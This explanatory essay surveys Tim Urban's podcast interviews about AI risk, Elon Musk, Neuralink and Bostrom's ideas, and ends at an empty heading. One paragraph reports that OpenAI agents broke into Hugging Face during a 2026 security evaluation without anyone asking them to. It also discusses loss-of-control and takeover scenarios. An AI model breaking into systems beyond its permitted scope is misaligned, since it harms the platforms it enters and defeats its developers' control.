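# Tim Urban's podcast interviews on AI, Elon Musk and the future of humanity

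## Tim Urban and the interviews in which AI came up

Tim Urban is an American writer whose blog, *Wait But Why*, consists of very long explanatory posts with stick-figure drawings. He started it with Andrew Finn in 2013, after about six years of blogging on the side. He has a degree in government from Harvard, and his 2016 TED talk on procrastination has had more than 60 million views. AI is one of his many subjects, along with cryonics, marriage, space travel and American politics. He has no background in AI research, but interviewers ask him about it because of two essays he published in January 2015. Between 2018 and 2025, AI came up in at least a dozen of his podcast appearances, usually for a few minutes in a long conversation about something else.

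Urban told Y Combinator (2018) that he starts a topic at two or three and stops at five or six, on a scale where a PhD is a seven or eight and the world's leading expert is a ten. He interviewed nobody for the AI essays. He read three books, some 200 articles and a number of academic papers over about two weeks, and he recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a foundation. When people ask for his own stance on AI, he tells them what the various camps think and which one looks a little more credible to him. His interviews are therefore best heard as a layman's report on other people's arguments.

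### The two essays of 2015

In the two-part *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), Urban sorted AI into three kinds. Narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess or planning a driving route, and was already everywhere. General AI would match the human intellect across the board, and superintelligent AI would far exceed it. In the first part, published on 22 January, Urban argued that general AI might be closer than it feels because progress speeds up. A man brought from 1750 to 2015 by a time traveller might die of shock. To shock someone else as much, that man would have to bring a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC to 1750, and the hunter-gatherer would have to bring someone from more than 100,000 years before his own time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil calls this pattern, in which advanced societies advance faster because they are advanced, the Law of Accelerating Returns.

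The second part followed on 27 January and dealt with superintelligence. Urban thought a machine that reasoned like a person but a million times faster would be impressive, but he put more weight on the quality of thought. A chimp with a brain thousands of times faster would still not grasp that anyone had built the skyscraper in front of it. He drew intelligence as a staircase, put a machine two steps above humans (as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps) and then supposed that it could improve itself. The smarter it got, the faster it would climb, in a process called an "intelligence explosion". It might take years to climb from the chimp's step to the next, but only hours per step once it was two steps above us, and at ten steps above us it might be climbing four steps every second. Urban meant these speeds as illustrations and hedged each of them. He saw two possible outcomes, which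 he named in the subtitle, "Our Immortality or Our Extinction".

Some terms need more precise definitions than Urban gives them. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. AI might cause such a disaster through misuse, when people deliberately use it for bad ends, or through loss of control, when an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Urban does not always make clear which he means. The "really bad god" he feared in 2018 could refer to either, while the "worst bad guys" in his 2023 conversation with Lex Fridman clearly refers to misuse.

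Y Combinator introduced Urban in 2018 as someone whose posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox had been read millions of times, and Urban recalled two MIT students telling him that his posts had led one of them towards SpaceX and the other towards AI. In July 2023, the organisers of a beginners' thread on AI safety at LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the subject, still suggested the *Wait But Why* posts as optional preparation. *Podcasts about Wait But Why*, an ivy.fm directory of publishers' episode descriptions, reprints their invitation.

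### Access to Musk

Elon Musk was among the readers. Isra Garcia, who interviewed Urban for the podcast *Disrupt Everything* in December 2023, described Musk as a big fan of the blog who had invited Urban to spend six months with him at SpaceX and Tesla. This description comes from Garcia's promotional text, as reprinted by ivy.fm, which also uses the phrase "living with Elon Musk", probably an overstatement. Urban wrote a series on Musk, Tesla and SpaceX in 2015, and a long post in 2017 on Neuralink, the company Musk co-founded to build brain-machine interfaces (devices that let a computer read signals from a brain or send signals to it).

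Urban researched the Neuralink post quite differently from the AI essays. He told Y Combinator that he visited the company, met all of its founders, many of them several times, and talked to other people in the field and to the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. He therefore knows at least one of Musk's companies partly from the inside, through access given by the people he was writing about, while he knows the AI debate from reading.

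### The interviews up to the 2023 book

Craig Cannon interviewed Urban for the podcast of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and published the conversation on 3 January 2018. Urban had no book to promote. Cannon asked about his research habits, the purpose of the blog and several new technologies, and added questions from Twitter and Facebook. About six of the 55 minutes cover the dangers of advanced technology, and Urban mentions AI safety by name only in the second half of those six. Y Combinator published a full transcript with speakers' names and times. It has small errors ("Neurolink", "the Firmi post") but makes clear who said what.

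Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, had Urban on his podcast twice. The first conversation, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tim Urban* (2022), is episode 264 and came out on 13 February 2022. Urban had still not finished his book after five years of work, and Fridman based his questions on old blog posts and tweets. The podcast's official notes divide the episode into 21 chapters, from aliens to the meaning of life. The AI chapter runs from 1:43:44 to 1:51:04, a little over seven minutes of a conversation that lasts more than two and a half hours. Procrastination gets almost 27 minutes and Musk about 25.

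Even those seven minutes contain less about AI risk than one might expect. Fridman asked Urban about his AI safety concerns for the near future and the long term. Urban never answered the long-term part. He replied that humans are easy to manipulate and that there is a lot to be scared of, then moved on to what excites him: sensors in the blood, software that knows a person's genome, and a drone that delivers the ideal meal at the ideal moment. He warned that he had "not done my deep dive" on the software and was speculating.

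The available transcript of this Lex Fridman Podcast episode was produced by speech-recognition software. It has no speaker labels, omits some short lines and garbles names; the Drake equation, a formula for estimating the number of alien civilisations, appears once as the "rake equation". Context usually shows who is speaking, since Fridman quotes Urban's writing and asks about it, but some remarks are easy to misattribute. Near the end of the AI chapter, for example, someone says that people fear authoritarian governments will abuse personal data, when companies competing to serve customers are more likely to use it. The speaker is almost certainly Fridman, responding to the meal-delivery idea.

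Urban also talked in this episode about starting his own podcast. He was excited but disliked the idea of interviewing people, because he cannot help joining in, and he thought he might mix solo episodes with conversations among friends. It is unclear what came of the plan. The biography in 20VC's *Scaling Wait But Why to 600,000 Subs* (2023), from a year and a half later, mentions the blog, the TED talk and the book, but no podcast.

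On 31 March 2022, about six weeks after the first Fridman episode, the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara released an interview with Urban on *Stay Tuned with Preet*. The main episode is about procrastination and political tribalism. Urban discussed AI in a separate bonus for paying members. According to CAFE, the show's publisher, he explains there why he thinks AI is "a more existential issue than climate change". CAFE's page for the bonus gives no year, but the ivy.fm entry for the main episode describes the same bonus, which dates it to 2022. This may be the only recording in which AI was the whole subject, but the public record of it is a single sentence. The comparison with climate change can safely be attributed to Urban in outline, but the wording is CAFE's and his reasons are behind the paywall.

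The occasion for Fridman's second interview, episode 360, was Urban's book *What's Our Problem?*, which is about how societies come to think badly. The episode came out on 20 February 2023, the day before the book. The Lex Fridman Podcast lists 18 chapters for the recording, which runs three hours and eleven minutes. None of them is about AI, but the subject still comes up, so a chapter list gives only a minimum for how much an interview covers AI. In a chapter on good times and bad times, Urban describes Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs run everything, then worries about what a few destructive people could do with powerful enough tools.

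The machine transcript of this Lex Fridman Podcast episode has timestamps but no reliable speaker labels. The software assigned some lines to people who were not there, including a "Jones" and a "Zukoff". The timestamps are about three and a half minutes earlier than the official ones, so the Culture passage is at roughly 34 minutes in the transcript and 38 in the published episode.

### After the book

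The book led to many podcast interviews. For 2023, ivy.fm lists 22 new interviews with Urban, most of them on tribalism and political polarisation. The publisher's description of the conversation mentions AI in only four. By far the most substantial of these is *Tim Urban on the path to AGI and trends in tech history* (2023), an episode of *This Week in Startups* that its host, the investor Jason Calacanis, released on 18 July. The chapters between 25:36 and 57:31 are mainly about AI and computing, including the road to general AI, "the dark paths of AI", what people will do when there is no work, and why the outcome is hard to predict. Excluding an advertising break, they take up close to half an hour of the 78-minute episode, about four times the length of Fridman's AI chapter. However, the written record is only a list of chapter titles, such as "the exciting potential of AI", so it does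 not include what Urban thought that potential was.

An interview on 20VC, a venture-capital podcast, followed in mid-August. The host, Harry Stebbings, asked mostly about how to build a blog. He also asked what Urban had got right in 2015 and what he would change with hindsight, which the other interviewers seem not to have asked. The published notes again include the questions but not the answers.

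Spencer Greenberg's interview on *Clearer Thinking* has a full transcript, and so does The Jordan Harbinger Show's *What's Our Problem and How Do We Solve It*. Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, condensed and lightly edited the transcript of his interview for *The Good Fight*, so it gives the gist of an answer but is unreliable for exact wording or for timing a topic. For the later conversations, up to Into the Machine's *Tim Urban of Wait But Why on Algorithmic Viruses, Cultural Antibodies* (2025), the written record is mostly publishers' descriptions. The dates below and the summaries of how much AI came up are based on those descriptions.

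| Date | Podcast and host | Occasion or main subject | AI in the description | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2022 | *Conversations with Coleman*, Coleman Hughes | Live event at TED in Vancouver | One of four named topics | Description |
| 2 August 2023 | *Clearer Thinking*, Spencer Greenberg | The book | A comparison: is illiberalism a bigger threat than AI? | Full transcript |
| 7 September 2023 | *The Jordan Harbinger Show*, Jordan Harbinger | The book | None | Transcript |
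| 25 November 2023 | *The Good Fight*, Yascha Mounk | Productive habits, and the book's account of American society | None | Edited transcript |
| 2 January 2025 | *The Winston Marshall Show*, Winston Marshall | Musk and SpaceX | Three short chapters, about 6 of 70 minutes | Description with chapter times |
| 23 June 2025 | *Conversations with Coleman*, Coleman Hughes | Polarisation and scepticism | One of four named topics | Description |
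| 3 October 2025 | *Into the Machine*, Tobias Rose-Stockwell | Technology outpacing culture | Algorithms and platforms, without AI by name | Description |

An undated episode of Conceivable, the podcast of the embryo-screening company Orchid, also came out after the book. In it, Urban discusses why AI is so hard for hunter-gatherer brains to deal with, makes some predictions about AI spouses, and gives a few details of another book he is writing.

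## Advanced AI as a source of extreme good and extreme harm

In episode 360 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Urban made his fullest case that technology could either save or ruin humanity. Most of his argument concerns technology in general. He treats AI as one of several powerful tools and never says how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

### The 1,000-page book

Urban starts his case with an image from *What's Our Problem?*, which pictures human history as a 1,000-page book with 250 years on each page. Hunter-gatherers fill the first 950 pages. Recorded history starts near page 976, and the period since the birth of Christ takes up about eight pages. The last page runs from 1770 to 2020 and covers nearly all of industrial civilisation.

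In 2018 Urban had described to Y Combinator a shorter version of this book of human history, with 500 pages covering two centuries each. The Industrial Revolution begins at the top of page 500. On that page the world's population grows from under a billion to seven billion, and people who used to travel on foot or by sailboat start to fly. An alien reading the book would be bored for 450 pages and then riveted. Urban thought page 501 would bring either the best part of the human story or the end of the book.

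The image shows how unusual the present is, but Urban needs a separate argument to show that the next page will be dangerous. In a passage Fridman read aloud from the 2023 book, Urban argues that more technology means better good times but also "badder bad times", and that if both keep growing exponentially, a bad enough time will destroy us, however good the good times have become. His evidence is the 20th century. It was the best yet for income per head, life expectancy, poverty and disease, but it also had the biggest wars, the biggest genocide, an enormous economic depression and, in nuclear weapons, the biggest existential threat up to then.

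On this argument, the bad could end humanity without ever outgrowing the good, because we cannot recover from extinction. If, for illustration, every 250-year page of human history carried a 10% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving ten more pages would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, however pleasant those pages were. A species that wants to last has to keep reducing the risk, which is why Urban asks whether enough good could protect us against the bad.

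I put less weight on the trend in disasters than Urban does. In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he said that the evils of the 20th century were the worst ever in absolute magnitude. But far more people were alive to suffer them, and the trend in the share of humanity killed is much less clear. Nuclear weapons are better evidence, because before 1945 nobody had a weapon that could plausibly threaten civilisation as a whole.

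Fridman asked what percentage of possible futures turn out unimaginably good and what percentage unimaginably bad. Urban gave no number. He talked about fallen civilisations and wondered whether America had peaked in the 1990s, but said he had no confidence in that opinion either. He compared judging such trends from the inside to running a few miles along a beach and trying to work out the shape of the coastline. In 2022 he had been more confident that the future would be extreme. He described humanity then as a canoe five million miles long, in which everyone has one oar, approaching a fork between utopia and dystopia. He thought a merely okay future was unlikely.

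### Microwaved sand

Urban borrowed an example from Bostrom to illustrate a harm that could end civilization. If people could make nuclear weapons by microwaving sand, he told Fridman, we would probably be in the Stone Age, because 0.001% of people would love to destroy all of humanity. In a world of 8 billion, that is 80,000 people. Urban gave no source for the percentage, and it sounds like a guess, but even a percentage a thousand times smaller would mean 80 people.

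Urban somewhat blurs the difference between destroying humanity and destroying a city. He imagines a 16-year-old with severe mental health problems who would shoot up a school today, but in the microwave world blows up a city and inspires copycats. Eighty such people would cause the worst disaster in history without ending the species, while eighty thousand could hit every city on Earth.

The microwaved sand example is a variant of an idea in Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided one mainly by luck. Nuclear bombs turned out to need scarce materials and a large industrial effort, but physicists could not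 have known this before they did the physics. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough to make one.

Bostrom argues that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at stopping individuals and at coordinating between states. He considers very intrusive policing as one way to do this. Urban adopted Bostrom's example of microwaved sand but not the policing. Urban's preferred remedy, open discussion, might help a society agree on how to respond to microwaved sand, but it would not dissuade all 80,000 people from using it.

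A serious objection is that defences improve too. By Urban's own figure, there are 99,999 other people for every would-be destroyer, and they have most of the money, the laboratories and the police. New technology gives them better vaccines and detection as well as giving the destroyer better weapons. Urban would presumably reply, as he told Fridman in passing, that it is easier to destroy than to build. Bostrom's framework supplies a stronger reply, which is that a single weapon without a defence is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the defence has to be in place before the first attack. A city can still do almost nothing, for example, about a nuclear bomb that has gone off.

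I think the objection works for some technologies but not others. Whether AI resembles microwaved sand therefore depends on what it lets people do and how quickly others can respond. Urban and Fridman did not discuss this.

### The Culture and the dragon

Urban is an optimist by temperament, and he gave Fridman a detailed picture of what success might look like, based on Banks's ten Culture books, six of which he had read. In the Culture, space and resources are endless, and AIs will build a house for anyone who wants one. People still get jealous and occasionally murder each other, but victims have backups and only need new bodies, so being killed is an annoyance. The murderer is permanently assigned a "slap drone", a small floating machine that acts partly as a servant and prevents a second offence. Urban liked the thought that nobody would have to be so scared of "the worst bad guy in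 the world". He thought something like this could be part of our future, but admitted he was not sure how it would happen.

The novels assume AIs that are far more capable than people and also kind. Urban did not discuss how anyone would build them, which is the hardest question about advanced AI. A slap drone would not solve the microwave problem, because it arrives only after the first crime. That delay is tolerable in the novels only because the dead can be brought back to life.

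Near the end of the episode, Fridman asked what excited him most about the next 250 years. The answer is almost certainly Urban's because it closely repeats what he had said about death in 2022, although his friend Liv Boeree, a poker player, had joined them by then. Urban described Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which everyone has learned to accept a dragon that eats people. He put the toll at about 60 million a year, which is close to the number of people who actually die. He said we have Stockholm syndrome about the dragon, and that people who want to defeat ageing get called vain while people who have chemotherapy get called heroes.

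He does not want anyone to live forever, and doubts that anyone who understood eternity would choose it. He wants technology to repair people's bodies until they are ready to die. In 2022 he thought a lifespan of 50 centuries sounded about right for himself. He said yes when asked whether this was achievable within 250 years.

These two ideas from Bostrom favor opposite speeds. If death is a dragon that kills 60 million people a year, every year of delay is terrible, but if some inventions are black balls, haste could destroy everything, including the chance of longer lives. Urban holds both views and never tells Fridman how he would weigh one against the other. Anyone who expects AI to speed up medicine faces this dilemma, and I wish Fridman had pressed Urban on it.

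Fridman asked whether humans would still be around in 250 years, or whether AI would have taken over completely. Urban said that the optimist in him, "and maybe the stupid kind of 2023 person in me", thought we would figure it out. He then quoted a friend who invests in future technology and predicts only that the future will be weird. He did not discuss a possible takeover further.

### The AI safety question of 2022

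Fridman had given him a better opening a year earlier, with a question about AI safety that mentioned Tesla's Autopilot, Boston Dynamics' robots, recommendation systems and face recognition for surveillance. Urban began by saying that he does not think humans are very smart and that others can pull our emotions like puppet strings, as he saw happening in political polarisation. He said he was very scared. Within a few sentences he had moved on to wearable devices, which took up most of the rest of his answer.

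The health AI he described would use sensors, probably in the blood, to collect a hundred times more data than a fitness band does now. It would combine these readings with the wearer's genome, and possibly with chemical signs of mood. The wearer would set broad goals, such as gaining muscle, avoiding cancer or ageing more slowly. At the right time, the system would notify him that he will eat in 15 minutes, and a drone from a food factory would drop the meal through a slot in his wall. It would also notify him of the latest time he can have coffee, based on how he sleeps and when his calendar requires him to get up.

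Urban had called all this speculation. He expected most people to find it dystopian, but said they were wrong. He argued that nobody who had such a system would miss making bad choices every day, that today's one-size-fits-all diet advice would look primitive, and that people could save their attention for their children, their work and helping others.

Urban's proposal has some merit. Many people already pay a trainer or a dietitian to decide for them, and Urban's user picks the goals and keeps some choice over the details. But he had just said that humans are dangerously easy to manipulate, and he then proposed a machine that knows you "way better than you know yourself" and tells you what to do. Whoever controls it could manipulate a great many people. He said afterwards that society needs free speech to think clearly. Free speech might eventually expose an abusive company, but it is a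 weak safeguard against the misuse of a device that may detect your mood before you do.

### Which danger he has in mind

Urban emphasized loss of control in 2015, and misuse and unwise societies in his later conversations with Fridman, though this doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. His second essay opens with a quotation from Bostrom about an extremely difficult problem that humanity has an unknown amount of time to solve. Its main cautionary tale is about a handwriting machine that kills everyone so that it can keep writing notes. In the Fridman episodes, the people to fear are school shooters, tribal voters and whoever is in control. Urban also gives "superintelligence" a mostly different meaning there, using it for groups of people who think well together, such as good scientific institutions.

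The transcripts do not show that he stopped believing in the older danger. In 2022 he mentioned "some AI war or something" as an event that could kill everyone on both Earth and Mars, although he did not say who would be fighting. In 2023 he moved past the question about a takeover. He was also promoting or finishing a book about political tribalism and how societies think, and most of Fridman's questions followed it, so the interviews are poor evidence of what he thinks about AI.

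The 2018 interview with Y Combinator fits the simple story least well. Urban described technology as a god running towards us, good or bad depending on what we do now. His worry was about the people building it, rather than terrorists or voters. He said they are primates who want glory and success, so the god is "just being developed to develop it", without any larger purpose. He wanted society to make AI safety as glamorous as possible, with magazine covers and a Nobel Prize for whoever made the breakthrough, because he thought status would motivate people more reliably than duty. Since he hoped for such a breakthrough, he seems to have seen the machine itself as a problem to solve.

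Urban compared AI with climate change when he spoke to Preet Bharara in 2022, but CAFE gives only his conclusion, so the comparison does not settle the matter. Six weeks earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a speaker who is probably Urban said he had not studied climate change properly. Relying on other people's judgement, he thought it was "a truly existential thing", though he felt hopeful. Urban therefore seems to have ranked AI above a danger he already took very seriously. The ranking is easy to defend if "existential" is taken strictly, because climate change could do immense damage and still leave most people alive, while a hostile superintelligence might not. The ranking is much less informative about which of the two is more likely to hurt people in the next few decades.

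### The incidents of 2026

Loss of control was still largely a matter of thought experiments when Urban talked to Fridman. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This happened without a malicious person asking for it, so counting the people who want to cause destruction would not have predicted it. The harm was far from extinction, but the agents did something their makers had not intended, which the 2015 essays give readers reason to worry about. Of Urban's later remarks, his 2018 complaint that people build technology with no larger thought behind it is the most relevant to this incident.

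Cyberattacks by people using AI tools rose in the autumn of 2026, which supports Urban's expectation that better technology makes it easier for bad people to do damage. The attacks do not yet look comparable to the thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb by microwaving sand. A hacked company can usually restore its files from a backup, fix the vulnerability and carry on, but a city hit by a nuclear bomb cannot recover this way. The comparison would be much closer if a lone attacker could cut off a whole country's power or water for months.

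## Elon Musk, Neuralink and the settlement of Mars

Elon Musk wants Neuralink to connect people's brains to AI in case it outgrows humanity, and he wants SpaceX to build a civilisation on Mars in case something destroys the one on Earth. Urban has explained both plans to a very large audience. He admires Musk and takes his word on some of the hardest points, which affects how far to rely on his explanations.

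### Trusting your own reasoning

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Fridman asked Urban what makes Musk so successful. Urban said that Musk is very intelligent, ambitious and hardworking and has his heart in the right place, but that many people fit this description. He considers Musk rare in trusting his own reasoning over conventional wisdom, and called him "sane in a way that almost every human is crazy" in this respect.

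Urban thinks evolution made the rest of us crazy for good reasons. Someone who disagreed with his tribe 50,000 years ago about which berries to eat was probably wrong, because the tribe's advice rested on many generations of experience. Even false beliefs could be useful, because a man who told mountain worshippers that their god was just a mountain was likely to suffer for it. Urban compares conventional wisdom to a bucket that collects water as long as it hardly moves. The world now changes too quickly for the bucket to fill, but we still treat it as full. He thinks his grandmother's advice to live near the people he loves is wise because that part of life has stayed the same, but that her advice to go to law school is out of date.

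Urban draws his evidence from Musk's companies. When Musk started Zip2, which Urban describes as an internet advertising business, people laughed at the idea that anyone would advertise online. When he started X.com, which became PayPal, they thought nobody would put financial details on the internet. A friend made Musk a video of rockets blowing up to talk him out of SpaceX. The usual argument against landing a rocket for reuse was that NASA or the Soviet Union would have done it long ago if it were possible. Musk did the maths and disagreed. Urban thinks Musk saw the present more accurately than others did and had the courage to act on it, and that people give him too much credit for an Einstein-like mind or an ability to see the future.

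Musk calls this reasoning from first principles, a term from physics. You start with basic facts, build a conclusion from them and test it. For a rocket, the basic facts include gravity, wind, and the price of fuel and raw materials. The alternative is reasoning by analogy, in which you copy someone else's conclusion. Urban thinks copying is usually sensible, because working everything out afresh would take too much time and energy. He would save first principles for the few decisions that define a life, such as whom to marry, where to settle and how to raise children. He admits that he copies too, telling Fridman that he strongly supports nuclear power because smart people he respects had looked into it, although he had not.

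One objection is that Urban picked his examples after he knew how they turned out. Besides Musk, he mentioned the Beatles, Henry Ford, Steve Jobs and the founders of Airbnb, all of whom ignored the experts and succeeded. If bold founders succeeded one time in ten by luck alone, about ten out of 10,000 would succeed three times in a row and seem to have a special skill. The real odds of a streak are better, since a first success brings money and credibility for the second attempt.

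Urban partly answers this objection. He said that people who reason from first principles often fail because they have no conventional wisdom to guide them, and he mentioned other billionaires who had tried to launch rockets and failed. His claim is therefore the more modest one that independent reasoning is necessary for a certain kind of success but far from sufficient. The rocket example is also stronger than the others, because "NASA would have done it already" was a weak argument whether or not Musk succeeded, and an engineer could have checked his calculations beforehand.

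It is harder to tell independent reasoning from disregard for convention. Urban cited Musk's jokes and quarrels on Twitter as another example of Musk doing things his own way. Fridman said he probably wouldn't call that reasoning from first principles, and Urban conceded that Musk had not thought it through very carefully.

### Writing with Musk's cooperation

Soon after Urban's Neuralink post came out, the cultural critic Virginia Heffernan raised the other main objection with him, asking in Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs* whether he had taken any money from Musk. Urban said he never had, and that he had no contract or non-disclosure agreement. Musk's companies gave him full access and read his drafts before publication, but only to catch errors and proprietary information. He said they had never asked him to make anything look better and had not complained about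 the criticisms he included.

That is a good answer to the charge of bribery, but Urban added that if he had wanted to be really critical of Neuralink, he probably wouldn't have written about it. Readers would therefore have seen a favourable post or none, so the lack of a hostile post isn't evidence that the company didn't deserve one. Urban also wants something from Musk. He told Fridman that about once a year he reminds people at SpaceX, including Musk, that they should send a writer to Mars. He would prefer a trip that loops around and comes home, like Apollo 8.

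### Playing a song in the brain

Urban considers Neuralink Musk's most ambitious project. He told Fridman that settling Mars is "just a bunch of people going somewhere", while Neuralink could eventually change what a person is. He distinguishes its medical goals, such as helping people with paralysis, strokes or Parkinson's disease, from its grand goal of giving healthy people new abilities. He thinks the medical goals are much more likely to be met, and that meeting them would be a huge achievement in itself. He said Musk and his engineers would readily admit that the grand goal is a "maybe".

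His simplest example is music. A speaker vibrates, the air carries the vibration to the eardrum, and bones and fluid in the ear pass it on until neurons fire in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. Only the last step is essential, so if an implant could stimulate those neurons in the right pattern, you would hear a song without speakers or headphones. Urban thought this seemed really doable and expected it fairly early.

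His own research suggests that it would be hard to do well. His 2017 Wait But Why article, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, describes the cochlear implant, which helps deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. Most models had about 16 electrodes, and he estimated that matching the richness of natural hearing would take 3,500. The Neuralink team told him that an interface that could change the world might need to record a million neurons at once. The most anyone could record at the time was about 500. That number had been doubling every 7.4 years, a pace that would reach a million around the end of the century. If it doubled every 18 months instead, as the number of transistors on a chip once did, it would reach a million in 2034. Neuralink hoped to achieve that faster pace.

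Urban's more exotic example is direct communication between brains. He credits Musk with the point that language conveys experience poorly. Someone who has just seen a horror film might call it terrifying, creepy or eerie. Urban compares each word to a labelled bucket. The speaker puts a detailed experience into the bucket, but the listener receives only the label and has to guess what was inside. If implants linked their brains, they could share the experience itself. Eight people in a room could think without words and reach an epiphany together, and a designer could send a dress she imagines directly to a screen. Urban expects this to take practice, and imagines himself as the grandfather who begs the children to just talk. If it works, he thinks people will divide history at that point, as they now do between BC and AD.

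Scientists have already linked brains, though much more crudely. *BrainNet* describes an experiment in which several people solved a task together, using scalp electrodes to read brain signals and magnetic pulses to deliver them. The link carried simple signals rather than shared insights, but the people receiving the signals learned which sender was more reliable.

### Musk's plan for keeping up with AI

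The Wait But Why post also gives Musk's reason for hurrying. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, and feared that a small group might then monopolise its power or that the AI might go rogue. In 2015 he told Urban that nobody should build superintelligence. By 2017 he had concluded that his warnings had no effect and that he should help develop it well. Half of his plan was Neuralink, and the other half was OpenAI, which he had co-founded with Sam Altman and which was supposed to share its discoveries so that no single group got too far ahead.

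Musk wanted AI to become a third layer of the mind, alongside the limbic system, which produces urges, and the cortex, which produces thoughts. Both feel like part of you, and he thought an AI could too if the connection were fast enough. Typing with two thumbs is so slow, he said, that the AI would "just go by itself", and an AI that remained separate from us would be more likely to turn on us. The alternative to merging was to become something like a house cat, which he called a good outcome. Urban objected that even a person with an implant would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that the implant would not solve everything but said a much faster connection would help.

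Urban was half convinced by Musk's idea. He wrote that he went back and forth between deeply believing it and taking Musk's word for it, and that he was inclined to listen closely to someone who knew how to colonise Mars. By Urban's own definition, this is reasoning by analogy, and the analogy is weak because skill with rockets is little evidence of knowing how brains would combine with AI.

Urban repeated Musk's argument to Heffernan in 2017. In the Neuralink and AI chapters of his 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he talked about music, shared thoughts and health but did not repeat the argument. He may still have believed it and left it out because Fridman asked what excited him about Neuralink rather than why Musk had founded it.

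Part of the argument conflicts with Urban's later guess, in 2023, about how many people would love to destroy humanity. He told Heffernan that one Superman would be dangerous but a billion would be fine, because they would check and balance each other. If his 2023 guess is right, 10,000 of those billion would love to destroy humanity. The Wait But Why post gives no reason to expect the others to stop all 10,000, beyond the hope that good people will outnumber bad ones.

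### Ten bits per second

Musk's plan also assumes that the brain could send out information much faster than thumbs can type it. Zheng and Meister dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist types two words a second, at about five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

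The fingers do not seem to limit the typist's speed. Zheng and Meister looked at people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one requires about 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, before making any moves, which is roughly 12 bits per second. Figures for other tasks ranged from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, and one study of 17 languages put speech at 39. The famous figure of 10 bits per second is therefore rather loose, but all these rates are tiny compared with the billion or so bits per second that the senses take in.

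Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that one's inner life is far richer than one can express. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone.

Not all neuroscientists accept the figure as a measure of the whole brain. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which matter most for talking to an AI. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might still exist. But Jiang doubts that useful communication would keep growing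 with the number of electrodes. An implant might detect several words a person is considering, but the person would still have to choose one to say.

This criticism is a bigger problem for Musk's plan than for Urban's buckets. Urban told Heffernan that "pinkish" might cover millions of colours. Picking one colour out of a million takes about 20 bits, or two seconds at 10 bits per second. So it may be possible to convey experiences much more precisely without thinking any faster, and a good enough implant might help with that. Musk's plan requires the connection to become orders of magnitude faster, but someone who already speaks to an AI at 10 to 40 bits per second may have little room for such an improvement.

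An AI could make up for a slow connection by guessing what its user wants, as autocomplete does now. But the AI would do nearly all the thinking, and the person would contribute only a few choices per second. That might be enough to stay in charge of an obedient AI. It would not make a hostile AI friendly, so Musk's plan leaves the central problem of loss of control largely unsolved.

### What the implants do now

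Musk told Urban in 2017 that Neuralink hoped to have a product for people with severe brain injuries in about four years, and that people without disabilities might be using implants in eight to ten. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* called such timelines "pure malarkey". It pointed out that NeuroPace, founded in 1997, took 16 years to get approval for an epilepsy implant, even though brain surgery is common for severe epilepsy. Operating on healthy people would require extraordinary evidence of safety.

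The sceptics were right about the timing. Neuralink's first human recipient, Noland Arbaugh, got his implant on 28 January 2024. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since a 2016 accident and used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. A surgeon removed a piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant was meant to let him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

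By late November 2026, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study used to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that causes worsening paralysis, may be eligible. The implant remains experimental, and Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or when the trial would end.

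Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies of controlling computers and robotic arms and of turning thoughts into words, plus an upcoming one on restoring sight. All are for people with serious disabilities. The speech study is closest to what Urban described. Myle reported in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that an implant had turned a patient's imagined speech into sound, using a recreation of the patient's voice from before the illness, although Neuralink had not yet published peer-reviewed data.

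Neuralink's "Telepathy" device infers commands such as "move the cursor" from brain activity, according to the scientific review *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*. Despite its name, it does not exchange thoughts, as the linked brains Urban describes would. Zheng and Meister cite implants from other research groups that decoded imagined handwriting at 1.5 bits per second and attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute, about half the pace of a fast typist. This is a great improvement for someone who cannot move or speak, but a healthy person would still do better with a keyboard.

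### A million people on Mars

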